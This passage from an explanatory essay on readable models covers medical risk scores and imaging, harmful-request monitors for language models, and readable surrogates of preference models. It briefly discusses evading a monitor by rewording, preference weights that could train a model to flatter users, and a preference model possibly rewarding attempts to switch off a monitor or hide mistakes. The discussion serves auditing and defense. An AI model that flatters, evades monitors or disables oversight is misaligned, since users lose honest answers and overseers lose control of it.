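Medical regulators also ask for information more than for a particular kind of model. In joint transparency principles published in 2024, the device regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom called on manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. A well-documented black box can meet such a standard, so developers usually have to justify choosing a readable model by its benefits to doctors and patients.

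The choice is easiest for risk scores based on facts already in the patient's record. In the stroke data, a hospital that chose the neural network over logistic regression would gain nothing in AUROC and would have to explain a model on which both kinds of surrogate did worst. Doctors also have long experience with readable scores, and Rudin notes that they have written hundreds by hand.

Relying on a predictor that uses images requires more evidence. Rudin describes a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the equipment instead of the patient's condition, and argues that a readable model, or even an explained one, would have exposed this. A concept model might not expose it, because if the encoder used the word to raise its score for fluid in the lungs, the doctor would see only a high score for fluid. Finding the fault would require testing the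 model on X-rays from different equipment, or removing the word from the image to see whether the score changes.

The medical evidence so far also comes from records and stored images. Koh and colleagues' knee model, AsymMirai and Chanda and colleagues' melanoma system all had promising results, but none of the tests followed patients whose treatment depended on the system's output. These results can justify a prospective trial, which would be needed to show that patients do better.

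### Overseeing language models

A company that runs a language model may want to detect harmful requests. It can score each request on concepts such as "asks how to make a weapon" or "asks how to avoid detection", then fit a small weighted sum of the scores to labelled examples. These concepts are known in advance, so sparse autoencoders have no obvious advantage. Peng and colleagues describe a test on 500 concepts in which logistic regression on a model's representation and asking a language model both detected the concepts better than a sparse autoencoder did.

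Readable scores are useful here mainly for identifying false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful ones and 1% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of the flagged requests are harmful. A reviewer who sees that an alarm came from the feature "names a poison" can quickly dismiss a question about a detective novel. Reviewers should also sample requests that the monitor passed, because the harmful ones it misses raise no alarm.

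Openness carries a risk in AI monitoring that it doesn't carry in credit. Rudin argues that a good measure is hard to game, since raising a credit score should require becoming more creditworthy. However, users can reword a harmful request to avoid a monitor's concepts without making the request less harmful. The company's reviewers and auditors need to see the monitor's weights, but publishing them could help people evade it.

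What training rewards is a better case for discovering concepts, because nobody knows the full list beforehand. Developers often train a preference model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to produce responses that it scores highly. A readable version compares the concept scores of responses A and B:

P(A preferred) = σ(w₁(c₁(A) − c₁(B)) + … + w_k(c_k(A) − c_k(B)))

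where σ is the function used earlier to turn a sum into a probability. With invented weights, let a correct answer count 0.5, agreeing with the user 0.6 and each extra 100 words 0.3. Response A is correct but contradicts the user. Response B is wrong, agrees with the user and is 100 words longer. The sum is 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.4, so the model prefers A with a probability of only 0.40. A developer who saw these weights would know that training could teach the language model to flatter.

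Weights fitted to people's choices describe which features those people favored, while weights fitted to the preference model's choices form a surrogate for that model. Subtracting one set from the other, as Tan and colleagues did with risk scores, can suggest where the preference model departs from the preferences it was trained on. To confirm a weight on agreeing with the user, the developer can edit a response so that it agrees but otherwise stays the same, and see whether the preference model's score rises.

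Concept names need the same care. Peng and colleagues list a feature from US Congress speeches named "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". In one of its example texts, the speaker only suggests a way to raise an unspecified "it", which fits the name loosely at best. A preference feature named "agrees with the user" could likewise respond to politeness, and removing that feature from the training data would then fix the wrong problem.

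If no pair of responses differs on a concept, that concept's term in the formula is zero whatever its weight, so the data can't be used to tell how the model would treat it. For example, comparisons that never include an attempt to switch off a monitor contain no information about whether the preference model would reward one. Even if none of 10,000 randomly chosen responses shows a behaviour, its true rate could still be about 0.03% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n for n responses), and higher in situations that the sample left out.

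Concepts that nobody named can be detected only if they affect the outputs in the data. Suppose the readable version explains 70% of the variation in a preference model's scores. The other 30% might be harmless detail or include something important, such as a preference for responses that hide mistakes. The developer can look for a missing concept by reading the response pairs with the largest unexplained differences. But if the unnamed concept always occurs with a named one, the errors may be small, and the readable version will attribute the unnamed concept's effect to the named one.

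### A decision table

The acceptable loss of accuracy and the error limits depend on the use, and the builder should set them before testing.

| Purpose | Evidence required | Finding that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Make credit decisions with a readable model | Accuracy on new applicants, overall and by group, beside a well-tuned black box; reasons computed from the factors actually scored | An accuracy loss beyond the limit in any group, or notices that name the wrong factors |
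| Explain refusals by a black box | For each applicant, a query showing that changing the stated factor changes the score | A stated factor has no effect, or the surrogate would have approved the applicant |
| Audit a black box | Cases the provider did not choose; signed errors by group; a test with planted flaws | The surrogate hides a difference between groups, or misses a planted flaw large enough to matter |
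| Support doctors reading images | Tests at another hospital; checks of each concept; a user study with wrong predictions; then a prospective trial | Concept scores follow the equipment or site, or doctors make more harmful errors than without the system |
| Find a new medical measurement | Replication in new patients, with the measurement taken without the black box | The association disappears in new patients |
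| Flag harmful requests | Missed requests and false alarms on new and deliberately reworded examples, checked by people | Simple rewording gets known harmful requests past the monitor |
| Describe what a preference model rewards | Share of its scores explained on new pairs; edits that change one concept at a time | Edits don't change the scores in the predicted direction |
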